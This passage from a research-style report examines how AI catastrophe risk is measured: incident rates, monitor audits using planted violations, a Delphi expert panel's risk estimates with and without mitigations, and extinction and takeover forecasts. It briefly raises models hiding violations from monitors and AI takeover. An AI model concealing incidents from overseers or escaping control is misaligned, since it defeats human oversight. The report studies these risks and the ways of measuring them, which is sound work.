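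Researchers therefore have to study smaller events that might lead to a catastrophe, and they need to know how often such events could have happened. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is weak evidence of safety, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. A more useful figure would be the number of unauthorised actions per thousand hours in which an agent had the skill and access to do harm. If companies published this figure every month and introduced new safeguards on different dates, researchers could compare the rates before and after each change.

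Fewer reported incidents could also mean that models had become better at hiding them. Auditors can test for this by secretly planting violations and counting how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught all of 300 independent planted violations, the auditors could be about 95 percent confident that the monitors miss fewer than 1 in 100 violations of that kind. The result would not cover kinds of violations that nobody had thought to plant. Tests of the models themselves are also becoming less useful for telling models apart. Astra scored 100 percent on a hacking test called ExploitBench. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included the test's material, so it built a new version of the test from more recently disclosed flaws. METR's latest survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,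 2026), finds that the abilities most relevant to automated AI research are getting harder to measure.

Even good data on small incidents would not show whether catastrophe had become less likely. Safeguards could halve the number of false tips and damaged servers without changing the chance of an irreversible loss of control, which may have different causes. It would help if companies graded every incident on a common scale, by the harm it did and by how close it came to doing more. Researchers could then see how quickly frequency falls as severity rises, much as Steinhardt did for wars and famines, and whether a safeguard prevents severe incidents or only mild ones. The auditors whom the six companies have promised to hire could begin collecting these figures in 2027, if the standards due in January require it.

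## Expert estimates of risk with and without mitigation

Until companies publish such incident data, governments have to rely heavily on the judgement of people who study AI risk. Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts to estimate each risk twice, once assuming that governments and companies do nothing new about it and once assuming that they make a reasonable effort. The gap between the two answers is the experts' estimate of what institutions can achieve, but it doesn't measure the effect of any actual safeguard.

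### How the panel worked

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. This lets them learn from one another without deferring to the most famous expert. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

The 24 risks included fraud, biased decisions, AI-designed weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Experts rated only the risks they knew well, so each risk received 34 to 163 ratings. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, two of which appear here.

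| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. Saeri and colleagues gave the experts no further detail because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would influence the answers without meaning much to anyone. As a result, one expert may have imagined a few extra safety tests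 and another a licensing law with inspectors.

### What the experts expected mitigations to achieve

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5 percent, but only five stayed above 10 percent. Three of these were at 12 percent (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11 percent (power centralisation, and inequality and unemployment).

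The table shows the chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The mitigated figure for false information comes from the trade news site PPC Land. The reductions were calculated for this report from rounded figures.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
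| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 9.5 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 9.0 | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 7.0 | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 9.6 | 58% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% | 5.8 | 45% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They would be narrow if the experts all agreed, even on a wrong estimate.

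The highest risk estimates fell by the most percentage points. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, or they may have had in mind mitigations that are already under way. A high estimate also has more room to fall. The relative reductions favour this last explanation, since the estimates for dangerous capabilities and false information fell by almost the same proportion. The estimate for environmental harm fell by less, from 17 to 12 percent, a relative reduction of 29 percent.

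The estimated risk from competitive dynamics fell by the largest proportion, but the scenario partly assumes that result. A race is dangerous because it discourages companies and governments from taking precautions, and the experts were told to assume that both would take them. The estimates therefore describe the risk if institutions act, but not how likely they are to act. If there is a 50 percent chance of pragmatic mitigations, the risk from dangerous capabilities is about 17 percent, halfway between the estimates for the two scenarios.

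The panel expected mitigations to make power centralisation less dangerous, along with weapons and cyberattacks. In the licensing example, by contrast, a rule that reduces misuse also increases the risk of lock-in. The experts therefore probably had other kinds of measures in mind, or thought the benefits would outweigh any such trade-off.

### Smaller harm or later harm

Average severity also fell for all 24 risks, by 0.36 to 0.53 on the five-point scale. This is only partly separate evidence. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that the average and the chance of catastrophe come from the same 100 points. An expert who moves ten of those points from "catastrophic" to "severe" automatically lowers the average by 0.1.

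But the lower chance of catastrophe cannot explain the whole fall in the average. For false information, that chance fell by 5.8 percentage points. Even if the experts had moved all of these points to "negligible", four levels down, the average would have fallen by only 0.23. It actually fell by at least 0.36, so the experts must also have expected harms short of catastrophe to become milder.

The study can't show whether mitigations would make a catastrophe smaller. The top severity level includes everything from just over a million deaths to human extinction, so cutting a pandemic's death toll from 500 million to 2 million would not change the score.

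A five-year estimate also cannot distinguish prevention from delay. If the hazard rate is steady, the 12 percent five-year risk with mitigation would grow to 21.5 percent, the five-year risk without mitigation, after about nine and a half years. The panel's figures are therefore compatible with mitigations that permanently remove nearly half of the danger, and also with mitigations that postpone the same total risk by about four and a half years.

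### Why the percentages are so high

The 21.5 percent estimate is the chance of a catastrophe, which can be far less severe than extinction. According to MIT FutureTech, when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest severity level that any of them reached, so a financial loss alone is enough. If slightly more than two million people each lost a year's pay of $50,000, the total would exceed $100 billion and count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. This helps to explain why the estimates for inequality and unemployment remained above 10 percent.

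Saeri and colleagues first set the limit at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. One panellist asked whether "harm" meant all harm involving AI or only harm that would not have happened without it. Criminals would steal billions of dollars online even without AI, so experts who interpreted the question differently could give very different answers while agreeing about the facts.

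The averages also hide disagreement, which was greatest over the chance of catastrophe. A few very worried experts can greatly raise a panel's average. If five experts gave estimates of 2, 2, 5, 11 and 80 percent, for example, the average would be 20 percent, but the median, or middle estimate, would be 5 percent.

People who choose to study AI risk may be more worried than other AI researchers, and each expert rated the risks they had specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled general forecasters do. The same experts also judged both scenarios, so they could guess that the estimate with mitigations should be lower. Randomly assigning each expert to one scenario and comparing the two groups would avoid this problem.

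Adding up the risks would also be a mistake, because they overlap and can make one another worse. An AI system that helps design a bioweapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics does harm mainly by making other risks worse, as co-author Peter Slattery points out in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) therefore warns against combining the figures into an overall probability.

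Nobody can use the study to calculate how far mitigations would lower the overall chance of catastrophe without knowing how much the risks overlap. For example, with 18 risks that each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent if the risks were independent, but 10 percent if they all described the same event.

The estimates are also more than a year old. The panel finished before Anthropic restricted Mythos, OpenAI paused its training and six companies signed the White House accord. Some of the mitigations the experts imagined may now exist, but AI models are also much more capable, so neither scenario describes the world at the end of 2026.

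### Forecasts of extinction

Forecasters give much lower probabilities to much larger disasters. The best-known effort to collect such forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* says it brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of short-term predictions. The organisers used teams and cash prizes to encourage accurate shared estimates, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups did not converge.

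The experts gave a 20 percent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of human extinction, according to Longterm Wiki. The superforecasters gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The experts gave it a 3 percent chance of causing extinction, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

A catastrophe in that tournament meant about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasts from this and a later exercise that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. The different thresholds could explain most of the gap between these figures and the Delphi panel's. If disasters become rarer in proportion to their death toll, as in Steinhardt's rule for past catastrophes, a 21.5 percent chance of a million deaths implies about a 0.03 percent chance of 800 million. This is only a rough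 check, because the Delphi panel also counted financial and political harm.

In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people worried about AI and people sceptical of the risk to work through their disagreement together. The two groups' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and neither group changed its estimate much. Learning the answer to one of the most informative short-term questions the study found would narrow the gap by only about one point in expectation.

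The two groups' estimates were closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent. These outcomes are broader than an existential catastrophe, so the comparison with estimates of that risk is not exact. But much of the disagreement seems to be about timing. If the sceptics are right, institutions may have centuries to learn how to control AI.

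Some people who work on AI safety expect much less time. In a 2026 online discussion, one safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. Another estimated that a takeover would lead to extinction about a quarter of the time. Combining the two gives about a 9 percent chance of a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction, so estimates of risk depend heavily on whether they refer to loss of control or to extinction.

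### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

More recent forecasts show how much the expected danger depends on the speed of AI development. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid scenario, AI equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period.

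| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The two estimates are still five times apart by 2100, so the experts seem to think that slower progress prevents much of the danger. If it only postponed the danger by a decade or two, the estimates should be close together by then. Both optimists and pessimists explained that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

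These forecasts are not estimates of what a treaty or a pause would achieve. Progress could be slow because of technical obstacles, which would hold back every country. A treaty might slow only the countries that obey it, and it would also face the overhang objection. The slow scenario also describes weaker AI in 2030, not the same AI reached more carefully. A forecaster who thinks AI is much safer in that world could still doubt that governments can bring it about.

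The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70 percent. In 2022, superforecasters gave extinction a much lower probability than experts did, but in 2026 their estimate for this smaller disaster was no lower.

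Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031. For the experts, this implies a probability of about 16 percent by that year. The Delphi panel gave a higher figure, 21.5 percent, for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Part of the difference arises because the Delphi study used averages and included political and social harms. The comparison still suggests that the Delphi figures are high, or that many of the panel's experts were thinking mainly of financial losses.

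### How to test the estimates

By late 2030 it will be clear whether the catastrophes in the Delphi study have happened, but this will be only weak evidence about the effect of mitigations. The estimated chance that dangerous capabilities cause no catastrophe by then is 88 percent with mitigations and 78.5 percent without them, so that outcome is likely either way.

Forecasts of nearer events are easier to check, and some have been inaccurate. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. AI did so in July 2025. One surprise does not prove their estimates of extinction risk were too low, because a person can underestimate AI's abilities and still be right that people will control it. But the forecasters surveyed in 2026 thought rapid progress would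 greatly increase the risk. Anyone who shares that view and was surprised by the speed of progress should raise their estimate of the risk.

Predictions about governments are also hard to assess. In the 2026 survey, experts put the chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds at 25 percent by 2028 and 50 percent by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government issued the order that took Fable 5 offline. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the order because the model was already public. The forecast therefore remained unresolved, even though a government had just taken an equally drastic step.

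Forecasts of cybercrime losses can be tested more regularly. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, they expected $46 billion and $70 billion respectively. Comparing these forecasts with the annual figures will show how well the experts understand one kind of harm, although the figures also depend on how many victims report a crime. Researchers could similarly check the Delphi panel's estimates for lower severity levels, which events reach much more often.

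To learn how institutions affect the risk, researchers would have to ask forecasters about specific rules. They could ask one randomly chosen group to assume a law requiring the wait between models that Amodei proposed, and ask another group to assume the same future without that law. Both groups would predict the dates of new models, the number of unauthorised actions and the chance of catastrophe. If a government then passed the law, researchers could score the first group's short-term predictions within a year or two, but they could score the second group's only if similar companies elsewhere were not subject to the law.
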